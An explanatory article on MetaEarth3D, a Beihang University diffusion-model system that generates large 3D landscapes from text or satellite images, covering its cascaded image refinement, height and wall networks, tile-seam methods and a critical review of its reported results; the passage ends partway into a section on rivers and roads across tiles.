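# MetaEarth3D: how a Beihang University model generates large 3D landscapes from text or satellite images

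## What MetaEarth3D is, and the ideas needed to follow it

MetaEarth3D is an artificial intelligence system that generates three-dimensional landscapes. A user gives it a written description or a coarse satellite image, and it returns a 3D surface with pictures laid over it, much like the terrain in a video game. Researchers at Beihang University in Beijing built it mainly to train the software that drones and other aircraft use to interpret their surroundings.

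*MetaEarth3D* (Cao, Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists mountains, deserts, snowfields, coastlines and cities among the scenes the model can produce. According to DeepTech深科技's *北航团队让AI开始“造地球”* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the output loads directly into game engines such as Unreal Engine and Unity. A virtual camera can then fly through it along any path. DeepTech reports that generating 17 square kilometres of city takes about two hours on one consumer graphics card. One of the team's demonstration terrains is much less detailed but covers about 4,300 square kilometres, slightly more than Rhode Island.

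The team describes this as "world-scale" generation. The phrase can fairly mean that the training images come from all over the world and that the method sets no fixed limit on the size of a scene. Nobody has generated a whole planet, and at the speed DeepTech gives, one graphics card would need about 2,000 years to cover the Earth's land surface in city-level detail.

MetaEarth3D is by Jinqi Cao, Zhiping Yu, Baihong Lin, Chenyang Liu, Zhenwei Shi and Zhengxia Zou. Shi directs the LEVIR Lab in Beihang's School of Astronautics, which works on remote sensing, the analysis of images from satellites and aircraft. The lab's members' page lists Shi and Zou as professors and Yu, Lin and Liu as doctoral students. MetaEarth3D extends the group's 2024 model MetaEarth, which produced only flat satellite images.

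The team posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in April 2026. On 6 September, DeepTech reported that the journal *National Science Review* had formally accepted it. DeepTech seems to be the only source for the acceptance. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a journal version or a revised preprint. The project page cites only the preprint, but the page may well be older than the acceptance. For now, the measurements come from the April preprint, and outsiders who want the code have to ask the team for it.

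### Diffusion models and latent space

Every neural network in MetaEarth3D is a diffusion model: a network that generates data by removing noise step by step from a random starting pattern. To train one, researchers take a real image and spoil it gradually. Each step fades the image slightly and adds a little noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

Here x_{t−1} is the image before the step, x_t is the image after it, ε is a fresh pattern of random noise, and β_t is a small number that sets how much noise the step adds. If β_t were always 0.02, a value used here only for illustration, one step would leave the image at 99% of its strength, and nobody would notice the difference. After a thousand steps, the original would be down to about 0.004% of its strength, and the result would be practically all static.

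The network learns to reverse this process. During training, it receives a noisy image and the step number, and predicts the noise. The training procedure measures the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that was added, then adjusts the network to reduce that difference. To generate a new image, the software starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. MetaEarth3D's text-to-image network runs for 40 rounds per image.

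Different static leads to a different image, so a single prompt can yield any number of landscapes. The network can also take in extra information at every round, called a condition, such as a sentence or a coarse picture. A network trained on images paired with conditions steers the static towards images that fit the condition it receives. MetaEarth3D relies on this at every stage.

Many diffusion models work in a latent space, a compressed numerical version of the image, because running a large network dozens of times on a full-size image is slow. An encoder network compresses the image into a small grid of numbers, the diffusion happens on that grid, and a decoder network expands the result back into pixels, though it can lose fine detail. Stable Diffusion, the widely used image generator whose architecture MetaEarth3D's text-to-image network follows, shrinks a colour image of 256 by 256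 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Three of MetaEarth3D's networks work in a latent space, while the one that sharpens satellite images works directly on pixels.

### Resolution, heights and surfaces

Ground resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, in metres per pixel, so a smaller number means finer detail. MetaEarth3D's training images have resolutions of 64, 16, 4 and 1 metres per pixel. At 64 metres per pixel, an image 256 pixels wide covers about 16 kilometres, and a city looks like a greyish texture with a river through it. At 1 metre per pixel, an image of the same pixel width covers 256 metres, and single cars are visible. It takes 4,096 of these 1-metre images to cover the same area as one 64-metre image.

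These are orthographic images, which show the ground from straight above, as in a satellite map. They don't record heights, which geographers store in grids where each cell holds a height in metres. A digital elevation model (DEM) records the height of the terrain, while a digital surface model (DSM) also includes buildings and other objects. If a 30-metre building stands on a 100-metre hill, the DEM holds 100 at that spot and the DSM holds 130. MetaEarth3D uses DEMs for large terrain and DSMs for cities.

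Each cell in a height grid holds a single number, so the grid cannot record both the deck of a bridge and the road beneath it. A bridge in a DSM therefore looks like a solid wall across the road. The grid cannot represent arches, tunnels or overhanging cliffs correctly either, and any 3D surface built from it has the same limitation.

To turn the grid into something a camera can fly around, software connects neighbouring cells with triangles. The resulting 3D surface is called a mesh, and images called textures are laid over it. A grid of 256 by 256 heights gives about 130,000 triangles. On open ground the overhead image makes a good texture, since every triangle faces more or less upwards. It fails at the edge of a building, where the height might jump by 30 metres between one cell and the next. The triangles stand almost upright, and a strip of image one pixel wide has to stretch over the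 whole wall.

3D scenes have traditionally been stored as meshes, but much recent research has used two alternatives. A neural radiance field is a small neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density, without storing any surface. To draw one pixel, software samples many points along a line of sight and adds up the results. 3D Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many small translucent coloured blobs, which a graphics card can draw very quickly. Blobs work well for leaves and water, which are hard to represent with a mesh's triangles.

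The Beihang team still chose a mesh, which makes sense for its purposes. A mesh has definite surfaces, so software can measure the height of a roof or the distance to a wall, and its shape stays the same when the camera moves. According to DeepTech's report, radiance fields, splats and video-based methods all run into problems of scale, capacity or consistency. But the Chinese mapping company Amap chose splats for its own generator of city scenes, as IT之家's *高德发布全球首个3D原生城市世界模型ABot-Earth 0.7* (2026) reports.

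### Why not generate the whole region at once?

In principle, one diffusion model could generate a city by removing the noise from a huge 3D block of static, but this would take far too much memory. Dividing DeepTech's figure of 17 square kilometres into one-metre cubes, up to a height of 100 metres, gives about 1.7 billion cubes, most of which would contain only air. A diffusion network also needs many working numbers for each cube. MetaEarth3D's sharpening network keeps 160 per pixel in its most detailed layers, and a 3D network of the same width would need roughly 540 gigabytes to hold the output of one such layer. A high-end consumer graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory.

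Even as a single flat image, the same area is too big to process at once. It has 17 million pixels, and one layer's output takes about 5 gigabytes, in a network with dozens of layers. So MetaEarth3D works on fixed-size tiles, and the team had to find a way to make neighbouring tiles match.

Besides memory, the other problem is training data. A network that generates complete 3D cities needs complete 3D cities to learn from, and DeepTech identifies the cost of collecting and labelling such data as the main obstacle for the field. Flat images are far easier to get, so Cao and colleagues recast the task as "a set of tractable 2D generative learning tasks". Every network in the system takes in pictures or text and produces pictures. A height grid also counts as a picture, with brightness representing height in metres.

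### Image first, then heights, then walls

The team splits a scene into an overhead image, a grid of heights, and the textures of the walls. It then writes the probability of a complete scene as a product:

p(image, height, walls) = p(image) · p(height | image) · p(walls | image, height)

The vertical bar means "given", so the formula describes drawing an overhead image, then heights that suit that image, then walls that suit both. It leaves out the user's prompt or satellite image, which is a further condition on the whole process. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any three quantities, in any order. The approximation comes from using a neural network with limited training in place of each factor.

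For example, a user might ask for an apartment block beside a car park. The text-to-image network produces an overhead view, and the scale refinement network sharpens it in stages to 1 metre per pixel. The resulting image contains a grey rectangle 40 pixels long and 20 wide, some rows of cars, and a dark strip along one side of the rectangle. This image is one draw from p(image), and another draw might have put the block on the other side of the car park or made it L-shaped.

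Next, the height network receives this picture. The dark strip looks like a shadow 30 pixels, or 30 metres, wide. If the sun was halfway up the sky, a 30-metre shadow means a 30-metre building. The network learned to link long shadows with tall buildings by training on many satellite images paired with height grids, so it does no explicit trigonometry. It produces a grid with values near 30 on the rectangle and near zero on the car park. The picture doesn't show where the sun was, so 25 or 35 metres would also have been reasonable, which is why the team treats height as a draw from a distribution rather than a measurement.

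Ordinary geometry software then combines the picture and the heights into a mesh. The block now has a proper roof, but its walls still lack a proper texture. The four walls cover 3,600 square metres, compared with 800 for the roof. The software renders the block from eight directions and marks the areas without texture. The wall network fills those areas with windows and balconies, and a projection step copies the result onto the mesh. If the user repeats only the wall stage with new static, the same building gets a different façade.

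The formula would allow any order, but it makes sense to start from satellite images because they are plentiful and contain clues about height. Splitting the scene this way also lets each network learn from its own kind of data, so none of them needs a finished 3D city. The networks for the overhead image need satellite pictures, the height network needs pictures with matching height grids, and the wall network needs slanted views of buildings. The full collection has about 10 million images.

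The drawback is that information flows one way, so no later stage can correct an earlier one. If a patch of dark asphalt leads the height network to add a tower that isn't in the picture, the wall network will cover that tower in windows.

The team presents MetaEarth3D as one foundation model (a large model that serves many uses) with 4.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It also describes the system as the first of its kind at planetary scale, though other groups have built large 3D generators too. "One model" is generous. The system consists of four networks, which the team trained separately and on different machines:

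| Network | Input | Output | Parameters | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | A sentence | An overhead image | 1.3 billion | 8 NVIDIA A100 |
| Scale refinement | A coarse overhead image | A finer one | 1.0 billion | 4 NVIDIA A800 |
| Height | An overhead image | A grid of heights | 1.0 billion | 8 NVIDIA RTX 4090 |
| Wall texture | Views with blank walls | Views with finished walls | 1.3 billion | 4 NVIDIA A800 |

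The parameter counts add up to 4.6 billion, but no single network has more than 1.3 billion. A user who starts from a satellite image doesn't need the text-to-image network, so that process uses only 3.3 billion. Building the system from separate networks has a practical advantage, since the team could replace the height network without retraining the others. But it also makes the 4.6 billion total a poor guide to how capable any one network is.

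### How it differs from Google Earth

MetaEarth3D's output can look a lot like Google Earth on a screen, but the two work very differently. Google Earth is a database of real places. DeepTech explains that Google gathers aerial and satellite photographs, reconstructs 3D shapes from them, and stores the results on its servers. When someone looks at a street, the program fetches the stored data and draws it. IT之家 similarly describes the digital globes of the past twenty years as photographs of reality that developers stitch together, which limits users to what the cameras captured. That description comes from coverage of Amap's launch, and Amap has a generator to promote, but it is a fair enough account of how digital globes work.

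MetaEarth3D generates places that resemble real ones instead of retrieving stored copies of them. DeepTech says the generated landscapes match the real world statistically, for example in how terrain heights are distributed. Such a match describes large collections of scenes. A generated alpine valley can have a believable snow line and slopes even though no such valley exists in the Alps.

The two are not completely separate, because the team captured its training pictures of façades in Google Earth Studio, Google's tool for filming virtual flights over its 3D data. The distinction is also less clear when the user's input is a real satellite image. At 64 metres per pixel, each pixel covers about 4,100 square metres, roughly twenty times the footprint of a 200-square-metre house. Such an image can determine the coastline, the course of a large river and the rough extent of a city, but not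 where any particular house stands, how tall it is or what its front looks like. MetaEarth3D generates those details, so a scene based on an image of a real city will have roughly the right outline but almost entirely fictional buildings.

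## From a text prompt to a detailed satellite image

MetaEarth3D's text-to-image network produces an overhead picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The refinement network then sharpens that picture, or a satellite image the user supplies, by a factor of four at each pass.

### The text-to-image network

The Beihang group had already built a satellite image generator with 1.3 billion parameters, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Text2Earth*. They trained it on eight A100 graphics cards, in batches of 1,024 images and with a learning rate of 0.0001. *MetaEarth3D* lists the same settings for its text-to-image network, so that network is probably the earlier one or a retrained copy. However, the team never states that it reused Text2Earth, and it cites that paper only for its images.

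Text2Earth uses words in the same way as Stable Diffusion. A text encoder, which learned to match pictures with captions, converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. In each round of noise removal, the diffusion network calculates a query vector q for every cell of the compressed picture and compares it with a key vector k for every word:

weight of a word = softmax(q · k / √d)

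Here d is the length of the vectors, and the softmax function makes the weights add up to 1. Each cell takes in information from the words in proportion to their weights. A cell that is turning into water might draw mostly on "river", and another mostly on "farmland". This step doesn't tie words to places in the picture, so the network has to learn what "on the left" means from captions that mention it.

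The network takes ground resolution as a second input. When Liu and colleagues gave it the same prompt about white storage tanks at 0.5, 1 and 2 metres per pixel, the size and density of the tanks changed to match.

During training, they also hid the caption and the resolution from time to time, so the network learned to work without them. This makes a technique called guidance possible. In every round, the software predicts the noise twice and exaggerates the difference:

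noise = (1 + ω) · (prediction with prompt) − ω · (prediction without prompt)

If the two predictions for one value are 0.5 and 0.4, and ω is 3, the software uses 0.8. Liu and colleagues tried values of ω from 1.5 to 7, each time training a classifier on the generated pictures and testing it on real ones. The classifier's accuracy fell from 91.72% to 79.30% as ω rose, perhaps because strong guidance leads to stereotyped pictures. They chose 3. The MetaEarth3D team doesn't give its own setting.

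### One refinement network for every scale

*MetaEarth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version of the refinement network. That version had about 600 million parameters and was trained on 3.1 million images at 64, 16 and 4 metres per pixel. The version in MetaEarth3D is larger and adds a further step, to 1 metre per pixel.

Earlier systems that sharpened images in stages needed a separate network for each stage. Yu and colleagues used one set of weights for all of them. For MetaEarth3D's four resolutions, the calculation looks like this:

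p(x₆₄, x₁₆, x₄, x₁) = p(x₆₄) · p(x₁₆ | x₆₄, 16) · p(x₄ | x₁₆, 4) · p(x₁ | x₄, 1)

Here x₆₄ is the image at 64 metres per pixel, and so on. The first factor represents the starting image, and the other three represent passes through the same network. Each image depends only on the one before it and on the target resolution, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. The reasoning is that a sharp image already contains the coarser ones. For example, averaging the 16-metre image's pixels in blocks of 4 by 4 gives the 64-metre image, so the earlier image adds no information. This is roughly true of real photographs, but a generated image might not average back to its input exactly.

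The general version of this formula in the MetaEarth3D paper wrongly gives the next resolution as s_(i+1) = N · s_i, with s in metres per pixel. With N = 4, that would take 64 metres per pixel to 256, which is coarser. The rule should be s_(i+1) = s_i / N. The product also has one factor too many. These errors are almost certainly in the write-up and not in the software, since the resolutions the team lists get finer at each step.

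In each pass, the network takes a coarse patch of 64 by 64 pixels and produces one of 256 by 256. An encoder extracts features from the coarse patch, and other layers enlarge them to 256 by 256. The software stacks these features onto the noisy picture like extra colour channels, so each noisy pixel is paired with a description of the ground at that spot.

The target resolution enters as a number, s. The software calculates cos(s · f) and sin(s · f) for a range of frequencies f, which gives each resolution its own pattern. At f = 0.1, for example, the cosines for 16, 4 and 1 metres are about −0.03, 0.92 and 1.00. A small network turns the pattern into a vector and adds it to a similar vector for the step number. The sum then adjusts the features h inside the main network:

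h ← (1 + a) · h + b

The values a and b come from the combined vector, so the same weights can turn a bright speck into a warehouse at one scale and a car at another.

This resolution input does not always help. When Yu and colleagues removed it, the FID (lower is better) rose from 23.97 to 27.79 at 64 metres per pixel, but only from 13.32 to 13.43 at 4 metres. In the southern hemisphere, the network did better without it at all three resolutions. Their explanation is that the deserts and forests there look much the same at every scale.

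The choice of training pairs mattered more. A real 16-metre image and a real 4-metre image of the same place usually come from different sensors and dates, so they don't match. Yu and colleagues made their own pairs by degrading sharp images twice with blur, resizing, noise and JPEG compression. This also prepared the network for its own imperfect output, which becomes its input from the second pass onwards. Given real 16-metre images, a network trained this way had an FID of 78.72, against 148.31 for one trained on simply shrunken images. The MetaEarth3D paper doesn't mention using this method for its satellite images, but the team presumably kept it.

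The network's FID at 4 metres was 13.32 when its input was shrunken copies of real 4-metre images, but a much worse 84.75 when its input was real 16-metre images. Some of that gap may be harmless, since a believable picture can score badly just for keeping the colours of another sensor. But anyone who starts MetaEarth3D from a satellite image is also using real input, and the team reports no scores for the separate passes.

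### A worked example

Suppose a user supplies a patch of 64 by 64 pixels at 64 metres per pixel. It covers 4,096 metres on each side, or about 17 square kilometres. Three passes turn it into this:

| Metres per pixel | Width in pixels | Total pixels | Pixels covered by a 12-by-12-metre house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 4,096 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1,024 | about 1 million | 9 |
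| 1 | 4,096 | about 17 million | 144 |

The first pass takes one run of the network, the second at least 16, and the third at least 256. In practice, the second and third take more because neighbouring patches overlap.

The network has to invent nearly all of the added detail. The first pass mostly adds main roads, field boundaries and the outlines of very large buildings. Houses only become distinct blobs in the second pass, so their positions are set then. The third pass adds roof shapes, individual trees and cars.

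Information flows one way here too, so an early mistake carries through every later pass. A dark patch four pixels wide in the 64-metre image could be a pond or a pine wood. If the network treats a wood as a pond in the first pass, the second pass adds a shoreline and the third might add a jetty. Each input patch also covers less ground, from 4 kilometres in the first pass to 256 metres in the last, so a patch from the middle of an airport may contain only grey tarmac, with no sign of what it belongs to.

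Yu and colleagues also trained a similar network to go from 256 metres per pixel to 4 in a single step, with an input of just 4 by 4 pixels. Its images had blurrier features and less sensible layouts than those from the step-by-step method. Sixteen pixels contain so little information that the starting noise largely determined the picture. They compared the images only by eye, but the explanation is convincing.

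The 2024 model generated small objects poorly. Its planes and ships lost their shapes almost completely, which Yu and colleagues attributed to training images no finer than 4 metres per pixel. The 1-metre images in MetaEarth3D should help, though the team reports no test of this.

### The training images and their captions

The satellite images come from three public collections: Git-10M, Million-AID and NWPU-Captions. Liu and colleagues built Git-10M, a set of 10.5 million captioned images, for Text2Earth. They combined six existing datasets with a larger number of images from Google Earth. They picked some of the Google Earth locations at random and others by hand, to make sure the set included cities, forests, mountains and deserts.

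For *MetaEarth3D*, the team kept images at four resolutions, removed cloudy pictures and repetitive ocean images, and ran a restoration network over images with noise or other flaws. Liu and colleagues had already applied a similar network to all of Git-10M. They scored the results with a model that rates how attractive a picture looks, and gave Text2Earth its final training on the images that scored above 4.8. This restoration and filtering probably makes the generated landscapes look better. But some of the fine detail in the "real" training images came from a neural network, and the hazy or noisy views a drone's camera might record are rarer in the training data than in reality.

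OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the captions. The team gave it each image's coordinates and a scene tag such as "airport". They occasionally checked samples by hand and reworded the instructions when they found mistakes, but they give no error rate. The tag can stop GPT-4 from describing a runway as a road, but the coordinates let it name a region that nobody could recognise from the picture. That may help the image generator learn which building styles go with which places.

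The captions in Git-10M average about 52 words, so a six-word prompt is quite unlike the text the network was trained on. Liu and colleagues report a total of more than 5.5 billion words, but 10.5 million captions averaging 52 words would contain about 550 million.

The number of images in MetaEarth3D is also unclear. A table in the paper gives about 8 million satellite images after cleaning, while the text gives about 5 million. With the 1.2 million height grids and 1 million views of buildings added, the larger figure yields roughly the 10 million that the team advertises, and the smaller yields about 7 million.

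### The comparison with DiffusionSat

The team tested its text-to-image network on NWPU-Captions, a set of 31,500 images captioned by people. It used those captions to generate images with both MetaEarth3D and DiffusionSat, a 2023 satellite image generator that also builds on Stable Diffusion. MetaEarth3D's FID was 24.51, compared with 27.87 for DiffusionSat.

The test conditions could account for some of this lead of about 12%. The images in NWPU-Captions range from roughly 0.2 to 30 metres per pixel, according to the captioning paper *SEMT* (2025). MetaEarth3D was trained on images at four fixed resolutions, and DiffusionSat produces images of 512 by 512 pixels, twice the width of the test images. The team doesn't report which resolution it requested from either model, or how it resized the results.

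A more serious concern is that MetaEarth3D may have already trained on the test images. The team calls the test "zero-shot", meaning that neither model had extra training for it, and describes the prompts as unseen. But it also cites NWPU-Captions as a source in its account of collecting training images. The data statement lists the dataset among those used "to train and validate" the image models, so it may have served only for validation, though the paper doesn't make this clear.

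The images could also have entered through Git-10M. NWPU-Captions takes its images from an older collection, NWPU-RESISC45, according to *Sentinel2Cap* (2026), a paper on another captioned dataset. In *Towards Geospatial Foundation Models via Continual Pretraining*, Mendieta, Han and colleagues (2023) included 31,500 images from that collection in their GeoPile dataset, which is one of the sources of Git-10M. None of these papers mentions the connection. The team may have filtered out many of the images, but it reports no check for duplicates.

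If the network did train on these pictures with GPT-4's captions, the human-written prompts would still be new to it, but the training could still improve its FID, which compares only the pictures. Results for Text2Earth suggest how much such training can matter. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Uni-RS* that Text2Earth's FID on the RSICD benchmark was 67.92 without training on that dataset and 24.49 with it. On two other benchmarks, extra training on similar data lowered the score by less than one point. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a model has trained on the test images, but MetaEarth3D's lead of 3.36 points is small enough that such training could explain it. The comparison is weak evidence that MetaEarth3D generates better satellite images than DiffusionSat.

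### How closely a prompt controls the layout

A model with a low FID can still get details of the prompt wrong. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, tested this with 126 captions, each placing an object in one cell of a 3-by-3 grid. They trained MetaQuery, which joins a language model to an image generator, on satellite images. When they showed it a real picture and asked where the object was, it picked the right cell 82.54% of the time. When they asked it to draw the same thing from text, it produced the object in 80.95% of cases but put it in the right cell in only 47.62%. Show-o, a second model of this type, had a similar gap between locating objects and placing them.

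Text2Earth can't describe pictures, so it has no such gap, but it also has trouble with placement, putting the object in the right cell 63.40% of the time. If MetaEarth3D's text-to-image network is closely related to Text2Earth, a user who asks for a stadium in the top left corner should expect it to be missing or misplaced about a third of the time. That estimate is rough, since 126 captions leave a margin of about eight percentage points either way, and Zhang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own model.

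Counting is another problem. Liu and colleagues asked Text2Earth for twelve storage tanks and got nine, and a request for seven fields produced eight.

Better training can fix much of the placement problem. Zhang and colleagues had their model write a plan of the layout before drawing, which raised its score from 47.62% to 54%. They then trained part of the model to track location words, and added rotated copies of the training images with matching captions, so that "north of" became "east of" after a quarter turn. With all three changes, the score reached 80.16%. The Beihang team could probably use the rotated captions without redesigning its network.

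A prompt can only control what is visible in the first image, because the network that refines the image receives no text. Better training of the text-to-image network wouldn't solve this. A prompt can ask for a car park with a row of trees at 1 metre per pixel, but at 64 metres per pixel a red-roofed station by the river would be too small to show.

For large scenes, an image gives more control than text. Yu and colleagues gave their 2024 network a map GPT-4V had drawn of an invented planet, Pandora, and the network filled it with believable detail. This was a single demonstration without measurements, but it suggests that someone who needs a river in a particular place would do better to sketch a coarse map than to describe the river in words.

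## Joining image tiles without visible seams

MetaEarth3D joins the refinement network's 256-pixel tiles with a method from the group's 2024 model. Neighbouring tiles overlap by half and start from the same noise in the overlap. The method reduces seams a lot but doesn't guarantee a perfect join, although the paper claims it does. It also can't make a river or a road follow a sensible course across a whole region.

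### Why separate tiles clash

Suppose a blurry grey patch in the coarse image lies across the border between two tiles. The model might turn the noise into a warehouse with a blue roof in the left tile and a car park in the right one. Both results fit the coarse image, but they meet at a visible straight line.

Yu and colleagues attribute seams between tiles to the different random noise in each run and to missing context. Near the edge of a tile, the network has no information about the ground beyond it, so it could easily turn the last few metres of a runway into a road.

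*InfiniteDiffusion* (Goslin, 2025) measured how much tiling without blending degrades generated height maps. Tiles placed side by side had an FID of 74.44, compared with 12.72 for single pieces of terrain from the same model (lower is better).

### The shared-noise method

For each pass of the refinement network, the procedure is as follows:

1. The software cuts the coarse image into windows of 64 by 64 pixels, moving 32 pixels at a time. Each window shares half its area with the next.
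2. It gives every window a starting pattern of static, 256 by 256 pixels in size. Wherever two windows overlap, their static is identical.
3. It runs the network on each window separately, with a sampling method that adds no further randomness.
4. It assembles the finished windows into one large image.

Most pixels appear in four windows, and neither paper explains which version the software keeps. Cutting along the middle of each overlap would make sense, since that line is as far as possible from the edges of both windows.

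The sampling method in the third step is DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models). Ordinary diffusion sampling adds a little fresh static after each round of noise removal, so two runs from the same starting point drift apart. DDIM makes this optional:

x_(t−1) = √α_(t−1) · x̂ + √(1 − α_(t−1) − σ_t²) · ε̂ + σ_t · ε

Here x̂ is the network's current estimate of the finished image, ε̂ is the noise it predicts, and ε is fresh static. The number α_(t−1) sets how strongly the image shows through at that step, and σ_t sets the amount of fresh static. Yu and colleagues set σ_t to zero, which removes the last term. The finished image then depends only on the starting static and the conditions (the coarse image and the target resolution). They used 50 rounds per window.

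Yu and colleagues used the same noise for every quarter of every window, so the whole scene starts from one pattern of 128 by 128 pixels, repeated like wallpaper. At 1 metre per pixel, the pattern repeats every 128 metres. This is simpler than creating one large sheet of noise for the whole scene and giving each window the piece at its own position.

Differences in the coarse image normally hide the repetition, but they didn't in the group's experiment with 4-by-4-pixel inputs, where the blocks came out too similar to form a coherent large image. Deserts and calm seas might cause the same problem, because their neighbouring coarse patches are nearly identical. *MetaEarth3D* requires identical noise only in the overlaps and doesn't mention whether the team kept the shortcut.

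For the 17-square-kilometre example, the number of windows along each side is (input width − 64) / 32 + 1. The counts below are arithmetic from the paper's settings, which give 64 pixels as an example of the input size:

| Pass | Input width in pixels | Windows per side | Total windows | Total without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 16 metres per pixel | 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 to 4 metres per pixel | 256 | 7 | 49 | 16 |
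| 4 to 1 metres per pixel | 1,024 | 31 | 961 | 256 |

The overlap raises the number of windows from 273 to 1,011, so this stage takes about 3.7 times as much computation. In return, each window can be processed independently. One graphics card can handle them one after another, and the memory it needs for the network doesn't grow with the size of the scene.

### Does shared noise guarantee a seamless image?

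According to *MetaEarth3D*, deterministic sampling with shared noise "mathematically guarantees" that the windows merge into a continuous image. This doesn't follow, because a deterministic process is only guaranteed to give the same output for the same input, and two overlapping windows have different inputs.

Where two windows overlap, each produces its own version of the shared strip. The static and coarse pixels in the strip are the same for both windows, but each version also depends on the rest of its window. Those parts cover different ground, so the two versions can differ.

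They would match if the network calculated the strip from O alone. That depends on the network's receptive field, the area of the input that can influence a given output pixel. In 2024, Yu and colleagues wrote that their method gives "identical or near-identical content" in the overlaps. They claimed strict equality only at the centre of an overlap, and only if the receptive field is smaller than the overlap. The 2026 paper leaves out both qualifications.

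The network almost certainly fails the condition. The 2024 version contains attention layers, which let every part of a window influence every other part. The 2026 paper mentions group normalisation in its refinement network, but not attention. Group normalisation rescales the network's features using their average and spread across the whole window, so a bright snowfield in A slightly changes the values in O.

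Even the 2024 condition is too weak. The network runs 50 times, each time on the output of the previous round, so outside influence can move further into the overlap with every round. The centre of the overlap is 64 pixels from its edges, so the condition would be enough only if each round drew on no more than one pixel in every direction.

The mismatch is often small. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each output value were 90% of the static at that pixel plus 10% of the window's average. If the static is 1.0 and the two windows average 0.2 and −0.1, the outputs are 0.92 and 0.89, a difference too small to see. A visible mismatch is more likely where the coarse image is ambiguous. If A contains a runway and B contains shops, the same grey strip could become tarmac with runway markings in A and a car park in B.

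Goslin's experiments come close to a direct test. Like MetaEarth3D, the simplest version of the InfiniteDiffusion method uses half-overlapping windows and noise fixed by position. It generates each window separately and averages the overlaps at the end. With Stable Diffusion, 50 DDIM rounds and only a text prompt as guidance, it preserved the overall structure of wide panoramas but introduced artefacts in many cases. When Goslin generated terrain from a coarse map, even this simple version produced no obvious artefacts. The coarse image is probably a large part of why MetaEarth3D's tiles join without visible seams too.

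### Sharing noise for height maps

The height network works in a latent space, which is a compressed grid, so the team had to adapt the method. The software cuts overlapping windows from the full-size overhead image but matches their noise on the compressed grid. In Stable Diffusion's latent space, one cell corresponds to 8 by 8 pixels. At that compression, a 128-pixel overlap becomes 16 columns of cells, and the software gives both windows the same noise in those columns.

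This relies on the encoder and decoder preserving the position of each feature, which they do fairly well. But each compressed cell also draws on pixels around it, and the decoder mixes neighbouring cells, so agreement is approximate here too. Errors also matter more in a height map than in a picture, because a two-metre change in height puts a ledge across a runway, while a slight change of colour is easy to miss.

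### Measuring the seams

*MetaEarth3D* measures the joins in its height maps with the mean seam gradient (MSG):

MSG = (1/M) · Σ |difference in value across the seam at pixel i|

M is the number of pixels measured. If the differences at four points along a seam are 0, 1, 0 and 3, the MSG is their average, 1. In the team's ablation, the full method had a lower MSG than versions without overlap or without shared noise. The team calls the reduction significant but gives no figures in the text.

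Yu and colleagues do give figures for a similar test on satellite images, averaged over 750 generated pictures:

| Overlapping windows | Shared noise | Average difference across seams |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 24.67 |
| Yes | No | 17.88 |
| Yes | Yes | 12.58 |

Overlapping the tiles reduces the difference at the join even when their noise is unrelated, probably because the network has context on both sides. Sharing the noise then removes about 30% of the remaining difference.

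An average difference of 12.58 between pixels across the seams doesn't show that the seams have disappeared. Neighbouring pixels differ in real photographs too, so the average wouldn't be zero even for a perfect join. Yu and colleagues don't report the average difference away from the seams, which would show how close 12.58 is to normal. They do report that the joins are hard to see.

A smaller height difference across a seam isn't always better, either. If a seam runs along the edge of a 30-metre building, the heights on its two sides should differ by 30 metres, but a method that blurred the edge would score better. Comparing each seam with other lines through the same scene would be a fairer test.

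### Averaging the overlaps during generation

A common alternative is to combine the windows while they are still noisy. Bar-Tal, Yariv and colleagues (2023), in *MultiDiffusion*, keep one large noisy canvas. In each round, the network processes every window, and the software averages the results wherever windows overlap:

new value = Σ (weight · window's result) / Σ weight

If two windows with equal weights give 0.6 and 0.4 for the same pixel, both continue from the average, 0.5. Their later predictions can still differ, but both windows end with the same value for that pixel.

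Bar-Tal and colleagues tested this on panoramas nine times as wide as they were high, using ordinary Stable Diffusion images as the reference. The panoramas' FID was 10.3. Two methods that extended a central image outwards scored 18.4 and 45.5, and their panoramas often had visible seams and worse quality further from the centre.

Averaging doesn't remove every seam. In *SpotDiffusion* (2024), MultiDiffusion still left visible seams at 50% overlap and needed 75% to remove them, which raised the time per image from 7 seconds without overlap to 44. *SpotDiffusion* instead uses windows that don't overlap and moves them between rounds, so the borders fall in different places. *Linear Fusion MultiDiffusion for Fast Training-Free Spherical Panorama Generation* (2026) also describes the computation needed to run a model on many overlapping views as a problem.

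MultiDiffusion also has to process every window before any of them can move to the next round, so it can't generate an endless landscape. Goslin solves this by blending only once or twice. To blend a tile partway through, the software needs half-finished versions of its neighbours, and if there was an earlier blend, it needs those tiles' neighbours too. The area required for a single tile stays small with two blends but becomes impractical with 50.

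Blending twice brought tiled terrain close to the quality of untiled terrain. The FID was 19.78 with one blend and 14.78 with two, compared with 12.72 without tiling. In the Stable Diffusion test, the extra blend came about a fifth of the way through generation and removed most of the artefacts. An early blend makes sense because, as Bar-Tal and colleagues observed, diffusion models determine a picture's layout in the first rounds. The Beihang team could try an extra early blend without retraining its networks.

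Goslin's system can also produce any tile on request. The same seed always gives the same landscape, whatever order a user explores it in. On an RTX 3090 Ti graphics card, the first tile of 512 by 512 heights took 1.72 seconds and a neighbouring tile took 0.66 seconds. These tiles are much simpler than MetaEarth3D's cities, since they contain only terrain at 90 metres per pixel, with no buildings. Other systems, such as BlockFusion and WorldGrow, generate each tile from its finished neighbours. Goslin points out that their results therefore depend on the order of generation, and that they can't reach a distant place without first generating the tiles in between.

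### Rivers and roads across many tiles

Quattrini, Pippi and colleagues (2024) found in *Merging and Splitting Diffusion Paths for Semantically Coherent Panoramas* that methods that combine overlapping windows often produce panoramas whose parts match visually but don't form a coherent scene.

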